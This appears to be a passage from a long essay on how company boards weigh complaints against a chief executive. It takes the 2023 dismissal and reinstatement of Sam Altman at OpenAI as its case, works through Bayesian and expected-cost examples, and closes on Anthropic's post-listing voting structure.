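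The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal communications, documents and photographs. Sutskever's figure of 52 pages refers to the memo that the lawyers showed him as an exhibit. The larger count may include other material that reached the directors, though this is a guess.

Sutskever said that he wanted the directors to know what he had written and that he thought they should dismiss Altman. In the memo, he also suggested people they could talk to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He evidently did not expect the directors to rely on the memo alone, but he never discussed these suggestions with them and did not know whether anyone had followed up on them.

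Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he was worried that it would leak. When Musk's lawyer asked what would have happened if it had, Sutskever could only call it "a generalized concern." A copy survived and became Exhibit 19 in the lawsuit. Disappearing messages are better suited to warnings than to evidence, because directors deciding whether to dismiss someone need to reread the evidence, compare it with minutes, and show it to a lawyer.

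Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors. Asked why he hadn't sent it to the whole board, he said he had been having these discussions only with them. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

The second answer is a prediction, and Sutskever had reason to make it after working with Altman for years. But it covers both an abuse of power and an innocent explanation, since a chief executive who had done nothing improper would also try to stop his dismissal by explaining himself. By keeping the memo from Altman, Sutskever denied him the chance to prove the prediction wrong and prevented the directors from seeing how he would respond.

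Sutskever's testimony is fairly reliable about his own document, which he had in front of him as he answered, but less so about what other people did. Toner has publicly contradicted his account of the weekend after the dismissal, when OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. He remembered her as the director who most supported the merger. According to Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and disputed his claim that the other directors favoured a merger.

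### The memo about Brockman

Sutskever wrote a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman and sent it to the board too. Far less is known about that memo. Sutskever said at his deposition that "various lawyers", including his own, had copies. Musk's lawyer complained that Sutskever's side had not handed it over, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's side had known about it for some time and had never asked for it.

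The board removed Brockman as a director and chair the day it dismissed Altman, but let him keep his job. He resigned within hours and posted that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", according to Fortune (2023). Nobody outside the case can say what part the memo about Brockman played in the board's decision or whether its accusations were fair without seeing it, and Brockman can't answer it in public. The memo about Altman also contained an allegation about how Brockman had left an earlier job. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and had not asked Brockman about it.

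### From the memo to the vote

The four directors had to decide whether to remove Altman and how to do it. According to The Decoder, they agreed that they had to act quickly and take him by surprise, because he would otherwise do everything he could to stop them. He had a reputation inside the company for winning such confrontations, including one with Musk in 2018.

The directors consulted very few people before removing Altman. Altman and Brockman knew nothing of the plan, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, got little notice. Sutskever had not questioned the colleagues he named in the memo, and as far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Peter Welinder, an executive the memo listed as a witness. He testified that he recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing any of these people. The independent directors did talk to Murati, and they may have made other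 enquiries without telling him. A law firm investigated Altman's conduct, but only after his return.

The deliberations took a few months at most. According to Hagey, Sutskever called Toner not long after the discovery about the Startup Fund. Field reported that on 16 November 2023, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. The next day, the board told the public that it had followed "a deliberative review process."

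Eddy, who represented OpenAI, later asked Sutskever for his view of the board's process. He answered only when pressed, saying that it had been rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters." OpenAI had reason to want this answer, but Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, so the criticism applies to him as much as to the others. Murati told the court that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the dismissal.

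The directors could discuss Altman for months and still rush his dismissal because they seem to have spent most of that time deciding whether they could trust him, and little of it on what would happen once he was gone. Sutskever said that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way," but more than 700 of about 770 soon threatened to leave.

Altman joined the video call from a Las Vegas hotel. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help, according to the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by Karen Hao. Sutskever had also compiled the case against Altman, so having him deliver the news probably made the board look less impartial.

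### What Murati knew, and what she wanted

Witnesses disagree most about Murati's role. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", Reuters reported. If so, she knew that dismissal was a possibility when she gave him the screenshots. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She appears to have learned of the decision only about a day before the public did.

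Toner's account is the least flattering to Murati. She said that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that her own support would have legitimised it. Toner also complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her staff how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal.

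In the early hours of 20 November, Murati texted Altman that the board had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you." She evidently did not find the explanation good enough, since she was the first person to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. Sutskever signed it too.

At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that she had moved quickly once she realised the decision might break up the company, and that her aim throughout had been continuity and stability, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). This explains her actions after the vote, but not what she had earlier expected the directors to do with her evidence.

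The simplest explanation is that Murati wanted the directors to make Altman a better manager, while Sutskever wanted them to dismiss him. In her 2022 document, Murati asked only for better management from Altman, and her court testimony about it was consistent with that. This explanation doesn't account for Sutskever's "for a long time", but two people can discuss a dismissal for months without both wanting it. Toner's suspicion that Murati was protecting herself also fits the facts. An executive in her position had good reason to avoid taking a side, since she would have to work for whoever won.

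Whichever is right, the directors could have asked her before they signed whether she would tell the staff, on the first day, that she had raised these concerns and supported the decision. If she had said no, they would have known that their interim chief executive did not back the dismissal.

### Why the route worked, and what it cost

The complaint reached the directors because a respected insider vouched for it, a second insider had the evidence, some directors were ready to listen, and all of them kept it from Altman. A board member at another company could expect to hear complaints about a chief executive in much the same way. At OpenAI, each of these conditions helped bring the complaint to a vote but also weakened the resulting decision.

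Sutskever could telephone a director without an excuse, whereas a junior safety researcher with the same worries would have had to find a director's address and convince a stranger. He also had a vote on the board, which the three independent directors needed, but this made him both the accuser and one of the judges. A board that wanted to look fair would have asked him not to vote after presenting his case, but that would have left the independent directors with three votes out of six, too few to act.

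Murati's screenshots were better evidence than anyone's memory because the messages predated the dispute over Altman's dismissal. But the directors received them in Sutskever's memo, alongside his conclusion, and may have counted her as a supporter of dismissal because of material she had supplied for another purpose. The arrangement also kept her role hidden, which protected her from Altman before the vote but left the directors without a witness afterwards. Few employees could have known that their chief technology officer had supplied much of the case for dismissal.

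The directors' earlier doubts about Altman made them willing to listen to Sutskever. A board that trusted Altman completely might have turned Sutskever away or told Altman about the call. The same doubts could also have made the directors too easy to convince. If a screenshot shows Altman contradicting himself, he may have been lying or just busy that week, and directors who had spent a summer trying to find out who owned a fund would probably conclude that he was lying.

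Secrecy had the largest benefits and drawbacks. Suppose the directors had interviewed six of the colleagues named in the memo, and each independently had a 5% chance of telling Altman. The chance that at least one would have told him is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If each had a 10% chance, it rises to 47%. These percentages are invented, but small risks add up in this way even when each person is quite trustworthy, which is why directors who fear a leak stop asking questions so early.

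By keeping quiet, the directors gave up the chance both to check the complaint and to build support for a decision, which would have meant talking to many of the same people. If the head of the legal department had confirmed Murati's account before the vote, he would have had a reason to defend the decision afterward. The directors might have learned from a few senior researchers how the staff would react, which Sutskever had misjudged badly. Microsoft, if consulted, might have objected in private rather than in public.

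The four directors could perhaps have kept the plan secret while they collected evidence, then told a few more people once they had all agreed on what to do. But they needed all four votes for a majority, so Altman could have stopped them if he had heard of the plan and talked one of them out of it. Sutskever did change his mind within days of the announcement. Secrecy let the directors vote before Altman could lobby anyone. He lobbied afterwards, when most of the people whose support they needed were hearing about the complaints for the first time.

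## How directors can test a complaint

In November 2023, OpenAI's independent directors relied most on evidence from two executives, Murati and Sutskever, who both stood to gain if Altman left. Murati became interim chief executive. Sutskever had lost part of his role the month before and might have regained it under a successor. The directors therefore had reason to check the executives' complaints before acting on them.

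Directors elsewhere would face the same difficulty, because the senior executives who see a chief executive's conduct most closely are also the most likely successors. Junior engineers have less to gain if the chief executive leaves, but they have rarely witnessed the conduct themselves.

### A warning or a bid for power

To a director, a sincere warning and a bid for power can look the same. In both cases, an executive approaches the directors most likely to listen, shows them the worst messages available and asks them to keep quiet. The motives can also mix. Someone who sincerely believes the chief executive is dangerous will want a replacement, and may sincerely believe they should be the one. Sutskever seemed to expect ambition from anyone near the top, saying at his deposition that whoever ended up in charge of artificial general intelligence would most likely be very good at power,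 and that it would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians."

Directors can learn something from when a complaint began. Sutskever's doubts and Murati's written criticisms were both about a year old by the autumn of 2023. Directors can also ask what an accuser would lose if the accusation went wrong. A collapse of OpenAI would have wiped out Sutskever's stake in it. But he testified that he was not worried about his equity on the weekend after the dismissal, which he had not expected the staff to feel strongly about. He seems not to have foreseen the danger to his stake, so his willingness to risk it is weak evidence for his complaint.

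The same doubts apply to the people who defended Altman or attacked the directors. When Altman discussed Toner's departure from the board, he may have been protecting OpenAI from a director who had publicly praised a competitor, or trying to get rid of someone who supervised him. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, hinted at a motive for Toner by asking Sutskever about her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and about a marriage linking it to the Amodei family, who run Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association, and Toner has denied arranging the directors' merger call with Anthropic. Employees who wanted Altman back had a financial interest. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist and a defence witness in 2026, had a stake worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

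Directors can give extra weight to statements that go against a witness's own interest or preference. Murati said under oath that Altman had told her something untrue, although she had wanted him to keep his job. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports that Achiam thought the dismissal was a mistake but also said the old directors meant well and that their decision was not so unreasonable.

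### What a second witness adds

Suppose the directors start with a 20% belief that a pattern of deception is real, and that a witness is four times as likely to come forward if it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to apply with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the charge is true ÷ chance of it if the charge is false)

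A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The first witness's account multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, or 50%. A second independent account multiplies them by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. But a second witness who only repeats the first would say the same thing whether or not the charge was true, so that account multiplies the odds by 1 and the directors should stay at 50%.

Two witnesses are independent only if they learned what they know separately. Sutskever testified that most of his material came from Murati and that he took her word for it. On everything he knew only through her, he was repeating her account. A director who counted them as two independent witnesses on those points would have been 80% confident in the complaint when the evidence justified 50%.

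Sutskever had firsthand knowledge of some events, including what Altman told him about McCauley's view of Toner. The directors had themselves learned some important facts late. So the case against Altman rested on more than Murati's word, though on fewer separate sources than the memo's 52 pages might suggest. The directors could have gone through the memo with Sutskever and asked, for each item, whether he had witnessed it himself.

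The screenshots of Altman's messages are evidence of what he wrote, regardless of who passed them on. But Murati chose which ones to hand over, and Sutskever chose again from those, so they may not be typical. Almost any executive who sends thousands of messages a year will contradict themselves somewhere. To learn how unusual Altman's contradictions were, a director would have needed to read a stretch of his messages that neither accuser had picked.

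A witness's interests also change the multiplier. Suppose an executive who hopes to succeed the chief executive would complain 60% of the time if the charge were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The multiplier is then only 1.5, and the complaint raises the probability that the charge is true from 20% to about 27%. That is still an increase, so directors would be wrong to ignore rivals altogether.

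An executive's silence can also be evidence. Suppose an executive whom the directors question would report deception 40% of the time if it were real and 10% if it were not, which keeps the ratio of four. If that executive reports nothing, the odds of deception are multiplied by 60/90, or two thirds. If two independent witnesses have brought the directors to 80% and four other well-placed executives say they have noticed nothing, the probability of deception falls to about 44%. This works only if people feel free to speak, because where executives fear retaliation, a guilty chief executive may face as few complaints as an innocent one.

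These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. With the same two independent witnesses, a director who starts at 5% ends at about 46%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 94%. Directors who already distrusted Altman over the Startup Fund and a newcomer who had just met him could therefore hear the same testimony and disagree in good faith. A director who is sure of the pattern still has to decide whether it is bad enough to justify dismissal.

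### Checking without giving the complaint away

Every check directors make on a complaint makes it more likely that the chief executive will hear of it. The chief executive could then lobby directors or pressure witnesses, and a dishonest chief executive could delete messages. Directors can limit the damage by carefully choosing the order in which they act.

Directors should collect original documents before they interview anyone, because witnesses may talk about the inquiry and documents can disappear. A director can often request approval records or a fund's ownership papers as ordinary oversight, without mentioning a complaint. Toner reportedly did this with the approvals for GPT-4. Copying a chief executive's messages is harder to do discreetly, since the staff who run the company's systems work for him. Directors may also need witnesses to fill gaps in the documents. An approval log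 can show that a safety board approved one feature, but if the chief executive claimed on the telephone that it had approved three, someone who was on the call has to confirm that he said so.

Interviews with other executives fill those gaps, but they carry a greater risk of a leak. Directors can reduce the risk by starting with people who can settle a single fact. Jason Kwon, who headed OpenAI's legal department, could have told the directors in a few minutes what he had advised about the new model's safety review. He worked for Altman and might have told him about the call, but a question about legal advice need not reveal that anyone is considering a dismissal. Broader questions about character can wait until the directors are nearly ready to act. Holding those interviews separately and within a day or two leaves little time for witnesses to compare accounts or for a leak to spread.

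Outside counsel, lawyers from a firm that doesn't normally work for management, can collect documents and question people with more skill than part-time directors. They owe their client confidentiality, so it should be clear from the start that the client is the board or one of its committees. But they take time, and somebody has to approve their bills without sending them through the chief executive's office. A firm that hopes for more work from the company also has a reason to please whoever will be running it. OpenAI's old directors had advisers of some kind in November 2023, because investigators later interviewed those advisers.

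A committee of directors can exclude both the accused and the accuser from the inquiry. OpenAI's six-member board had almost nobody to put on such a committee, because only D'Angelo had no personal part in the allegations described so far. Sutskever had written a memo about Altman and another about Brockman. Toner's seat was part of the dispute, and McCauley was a witness to what Altman had said about it. A larger board could have found three uninvolved directors, though it would also have had more people who might leak.

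Hearing the accused carries the greatest risk because it ends the secrecy, but it is the only way to get some innocent explanations. For example, if the directors had heard Altman's tax explanation for the Startup Fund before the vote, they could have checked its specific claims against the filings, though they would have learned very little from his tone of voice.

Directors should probably hear the chief executive after they have secured the documents and questioned the main witnesses, but before they vote. The vote can follow within hours. If the answers need more checking, the board can put the chief executive on leave while outside counsel does it, though that would alarm staff and investors too. At OpenAI, even a few hours' delay would have been dangerous because the four directors needed all four of their votes, and they avoided that risk by not hearing Altman.

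### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI held a fuller inquiry only after Altman was back in his job. The directors who had dismissed him demanded it as a condition of leaving, according to the journalist Ronan Farrow in the podcast interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chaired the board's Special Committee that oversaw it. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023).

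WilmerHale worked for about three months, from 8 December 2023 until early March 2024. It conducted dozens of interviews with members of the old board, their advisers, executives and others, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It checked far more than the four directors had before the vote, and it did not need to work in secret.

According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his dismissal. The directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor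 told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

These findings are mostly about the old directors. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately described the board's reasons, so the directors did dismiss him for the reason they gave. The published summary does not resolve whether the accusation was true. The two findings about removal don't resolve it either, because a wide range of conduct allows a board to dismiss a chief executive without obliging it to, and misleading directors several times might fall within that range.

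WilmerHale also found that the board did not dismiss Altman because of worries about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's technology development, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers or partners. Mowshowitz pointed out that this list of rejected motives omits candour towards the board, which was what Toner complained about, and called for OpenAI to release the report. A reader disagreed, arguing that lying to a board would surely require removal, so the finding that Altman's conduct did not require it suggests that WilmerHale found no lies. That inference is reasonable if the investigators shared this strict view of lying, but nobody outside can tell whether they did.

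WilmerHale heard the charge directly from two of the people making it, Toner and McCauley. They said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

OpenAI never published a full report, and one may never have been written. Tech Brew, summarising The New Yorker's investigation in April 2026, reported that the inquiry had produced no written report. Farrow said he had confirmed that the lawyers gave their findings only in oral briefings, and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. He contrasted this with WilmerHale's inquiries into Enron and WorldCom, two companies brought down by accounting scandals, which ran to hundreds of published pages. The comparison is a little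 unfair to OpenAI, because those companies had outside shareholders who had lost fortunes.

A company can have decent reasons to avoid a written report. Employees speak more freely if their words won't appear in one, and an opponent in court may try to obtain it. Musk had first sued OpenAI about a week before WilmerHale's review ended. But without a written report, a director who joined in 2025 and heard a new complaint about Altman could not look up which of the old allegations WilmerHale had tested, whom it had asked about each, or what they had said.

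Taylor and Summers defended the review in The Economist in 2024, after Toner and McCauley had criticised Altman there. They did not accept the former directors' claims. They wrote that both women had given the review "ample input" and that its findings "rejected the idea that any kind of ai safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. The last claim goes further than the finding they quoted to support it, which was about why the old board had acted. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact they found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues."

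Their first-hand experience of Altman has some value, but it is weak evidence about his conduct in 2022 and 2023, because almost anyone would be forthcoming with new directors who were investigating whether he had misled the previous ones. The same limitation applies to the testimony of Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined the board in August 2024 and told the jury in 2026 that he had not seen OpenAI put profit ahead of safety.

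Some outsiders doubted early on that the inquiry could be impartial. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at Carlton Fields, said it "feels more like a showpiece" meant to reassure investors and employees. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, so a harsh finding would have forced them to reopen that settlement. Sutskever, however, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. He also said he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity, although the lawyers had interviewed him.

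D'Angelo's position may be the best evidence in Altman's favour. He had voted for the dismissal, and he was still a director when Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. He may have decided that the complaints were weaker than he had thought, or only that a second removal would wreck the company, which he could have concluded without believing Altman.

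### What the Musk verdict decided

In Musk's lawsuit, several of the review's witnesses answered hostile questions under oath, and the public could see testimony that the review had not provided. The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether Altman had been honest with his board.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the purpose for which he said he had given OpenAI money. The law allowed two to three years to bring such claims, and Musk did not sue until 2024.

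The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), so the case was decided on what Musk knew and when he knew it. The jurors did not decide on Microsoft's alleged role in the breach, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained.

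A ruling on the merits would not have settled the directors' complaint either. Jurors would have had to decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust and whether the defendants breached it, which is a separate question from whether an executive misled his board. The jury heard a great deal about Altman's honesty, but mainly to help it decide whether to believe the rest of his testimony.

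Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also said that he and the old board had disagreed sharply and that there had clearly been "a breakdown of trust", which is close to WilmerHale's wording. No court has accepted or rejected his former colleagues' sworn testimony.

It was also hard to tell whether Musk's lawsuit was a warning or a bid for power. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts while he ran a competing AI company. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

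Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for The Washington Post, did not expect the questions about Altman's honesty to go away soon, but he doubted that they would matter much to the people with power over OpenAI. He told Geoff Bennett of PBS that the company's big investors and current directors all supported Altman and were "all making a lot of money". He also said that OpenAI had grown faster under Altman than almost any company in history (Bennett and Holmes, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

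## Why a board may be unable to replace a chief executive

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were giving up their seats. Nobody had outvoted the directors, but nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave, which would have left the board in charge of a company with almost no employees.

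Directors at Meta would fail for a different reason. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, holds most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who dismissed him even if every employee wanted him gone.

A threatened staff walkout and a chief executive's voting control are both forms of key-person risk, but they call for different preparation. A board that fears a walkout can look for a successor whom the staff will accept and decide beforehand how much it is willing to explain. Neither step helps if the chief executive holds a majority of the votes.

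### Five days in November 2023

The board announced Altman's removal on Friday 17 November. Brockman and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned that evening. Pachocki's resignation was awkward for the directors because Sutskever's memo had presented him as one of the people Altman had told conflicting things.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not dismissed Altman over malfeasance or anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Within a day, staff had a milder account from a senior executive than the one the directors had published, and the directors did not publicly contradict it.

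Meanwhile, investors were pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. The dismissal put the purchase in doubt.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the directors named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Murati, who had held the post for two days and wanted Altman back. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

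Employees could now leave together for Microsoft, which had the computers they needed and a licence to OpenAI's technology. On Monday the staff published a letter saying they might resign and join Altman, and that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. They demanded the resignation of the whole board, two new lead independent directors, and the return of Altman and Brockman. About 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and eventually 738 of about 770 employees (96%) did.

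Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman's wife, Anna, had pleaded with Sutskever in tears at the office. His change of mind left only the three independent directors supporting the decision. They still held three of the four remaining seats, so they could lawfully have kept Shear in the job for as long as they liked.

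The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor became chair of a new board of three, with Summers and D'Angelo. In return for the resignations, Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct, neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat at that point, and D'Angelo stayed although the staff had asked for the whole board to go. The share sale went ahead, and Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer seat on the board.

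### Loyalty, money and the board's silence

OpenAI's later directors treated the letter as evidence that employees supported Altman. When Toner criticised him in 2024, Taylor replied that over 95% of employees had asked for his reinstatement. Many of them surely admired him, but signing committed them to little, since they said only that they might leave. Employees who refused to sign also had to explain themselves to colleagues who had signed. Business Insider later reported that many employees did not want to work at Microsoft. The threat was therefore partly a bluff, but the directors could not have tested it without risking the company.

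Money explains the number of signatures better than loyalty does, because employees who barely knew Altman also owned shares they hoped to sell. It explains the timing less well, because the sale was in danger from Friday afternoon but the letter appeared on Monday, after the talks had failed and Microsoft had made its offer. The staff already had reasons to want Altman back, and Microsoft's offer made it believable that they would leave if he didn't return.

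Toner gave another explanation in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said employees had heard that the only possible outcomes were Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. She also said people were afraid to oppose him. Altman said he respectfully but significantly disagreed with her recollection of events.

The directors gave the staff no specific incident to weigh against any of this. Bloomberg reported that even Shear, whom the directors had just hired, planned to leave if the board could not document its reasons. The board's silence does not explain every signature, though, because Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence and signed anyway.

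For most of the other 736, the directors' silence probably did more damage than any of their other actions. A full explanation would not have persuaded everyone with shares to sell. But if a few respected researchers had heard Murati describe what Altman told her about the safety review, some of them might have stayed neutral, and a letter signed by 60% of the staff would have been much easier to resist. The directors had a reason to say little, since almost any example would have identified Murati as their source.

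### How a small chance of a walkout can decide the matter

Suppose that keeping a chief executive costs a company 10 units, counting all the harm the directors expect from poor information and bad decisions. Replacing the chief executive costs 4 units, for the search and the disruption, plus another 60 if the staff walk out. If *p* is the probability of a walkout, then:

- expected cost of keeping the leader = 10
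- expected cost of replacing the leader = 4 + 60*p*

Replacing the chief executive and doing nothing have the same expected loss when *p*, the chance of a walkout, is 10%. Above that, replacement is worse, even though the loss from a smooth replacement would be less than half the loss from doing nothing. At a 50% chance of a walkout, the expected loss from replacement is 34, so the complaints would have to be more than three times as serious to justify it.

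The break-even probability is the gain from a smooth replacement divided by the loss a walkout would cause, here 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. A chief executive's job therefore becomes more secure as the potential damage from a walkout grows. A chief executive who personally handles every large investor and recruits most of the senior staff increases that potential damage without meaning any harm, and the board may well praise them for this work.

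OpenAI's directors could also back down, an option this sum leaves out. Suppose that backing down adds 16 units of harm to the 4 for the attempt and the 10 for keeping the leader, because the board's most independent members lose their seats and nobody will believe a second threat of dismissal. The total is 30, compared with 64 for a walkout. The expected harm from trying is now 4 + 26*p*, and the break-even probability rises to about 23%. A board that can back down can therefore take more risk, but employees who expect it to do so also have more reason to threaten a walkout, which raises *p*.

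The units are invented, and directors may judge the harm of a walkout differently from the staff. The letter's signatories complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission." This isn't absurd for a charity. If its directors thought a company under a deceptive leader was worse for humanity than no company, they would rate the harm of a walkout far below 60. But by Monday, a walkout would probably have led the same people to build the same models at Microsoft under Altman, with no nonprofit board above them. Judged by the mission, the harm of that outcome might have been greater than 60.

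### What research on ordinary companies adds

Large US companies dismiss only about 2% of their chief executives a year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) started from this rate and asked how costly boards must believe dismissal is for it to make sense.

In his model, nobody knows a new chief executive's ability at the start. Each year the board sees the company's profits and some other evidence, and revises its estimate. It dismisses the chief executive when a replacement, whose ability is also unknown, looks better even after the cost of the change. The higher that cost, the worse a chief executive has to look before the board acts.

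To reproduce the observed 2%, Taylor had to assume that the average board behaves as if a dismissal costs shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of this to entrenchment (directors' reluctance to dismiss) and a smaller part to a real loss for the company. In the model, shareholder value would rise by about 3% if the perceived cost disappeared.

OpenAI in 2023 looks like the reverse case. Its independent directors did not owe their seats to Altman's goodwill, owned no shares and acted within months, so entrenchment was weak, but the real cost of dismissal turned out to be enormous. Taylor's method may also understate real costs at such companies. If a board keeps its chief executive because it fears a walkout, there is no walkout to reduce profits, so the board's caution can easily look like entrenchment. In his model, boards also judge ability mainly from profits, but directors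 can learn little from a lab's profits about whether its chief executive is honest or careful.

It is harder to measure how much a chief executive matters, because companies usually lose one when something else is already going wrong. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) avoided this problem by linking Danish companies to records of their chief executives' hospital stays and comparing each company's performance with and without its leader at work. The timing of an illness is mostly unrelated to the state of the business, so a drop in performance is probably due to the absence.

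Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effect was larger for younger chief executives, in growing or family-controlled companies, and in industries that depend on skilled staff. Stays in hospital by other senior executives had no similar effect.

A frontier lab's chief executive should matter more than most, because the lab is growing quickly and depends on a small number of very skilled people. But a stay in hospital is temporary and nobody is to blame for it, so staff don't resign in protest and the board doesn't appoint anyone new. The Danish results therefore describe the harm from a leader's brief absence, which was a small part of the problem at OpenAI. In the example above, they are relevant to the 4 but barely to the 60.

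The finding about other executives may be the least applicable to AI labs, where a chief scientist's absence could plausibly do as much damage as the chief executive's. Yet Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI by the end of 2024, and the company kept growing. Perhaps OpenAI could also have replaced Altman if he had left alone and on good terms.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's board would also have to consider who holds the votes. The company listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. The founders had no extra voting power before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They now share control of the board with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

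In October Anthropic published the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. New stock cannot dilute that percentage. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could give away 98% of their own shares and keep their say over that vote. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which split the remaining 49.9%, but Anthropic warns that their holders generally cannot change the result of any vote.

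However, the general vote fills only three of the board's seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects the other four directors and can remove them, although one of the four needs an additional approval. If all four agreed, they would have the majority to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, even if the founders objected.

They would need every one of those four votes, just as OpenAI's four directors did in 2023, so an empty seat could stop them, and one seat was empty in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, listed three sitting directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president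 and chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust's directors were therefore half of those sitting, although Anthropic had announced in April that they were now a majority, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion. A motion with three votes on each side fails, and the charter then in force also let the chief executive break ties.

The founders' votes protect Amodei less than Zuckerberg's own votes protect Zuckerberg, because Amodei shares control of them with the other founders. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). With his sister's support, Amodei would need two more. Four founders could also vote him off the board, although only a majority of directors could remove him as chief executive. If no majority of founders can agree, the Class F votes are split in the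 same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders would decide.

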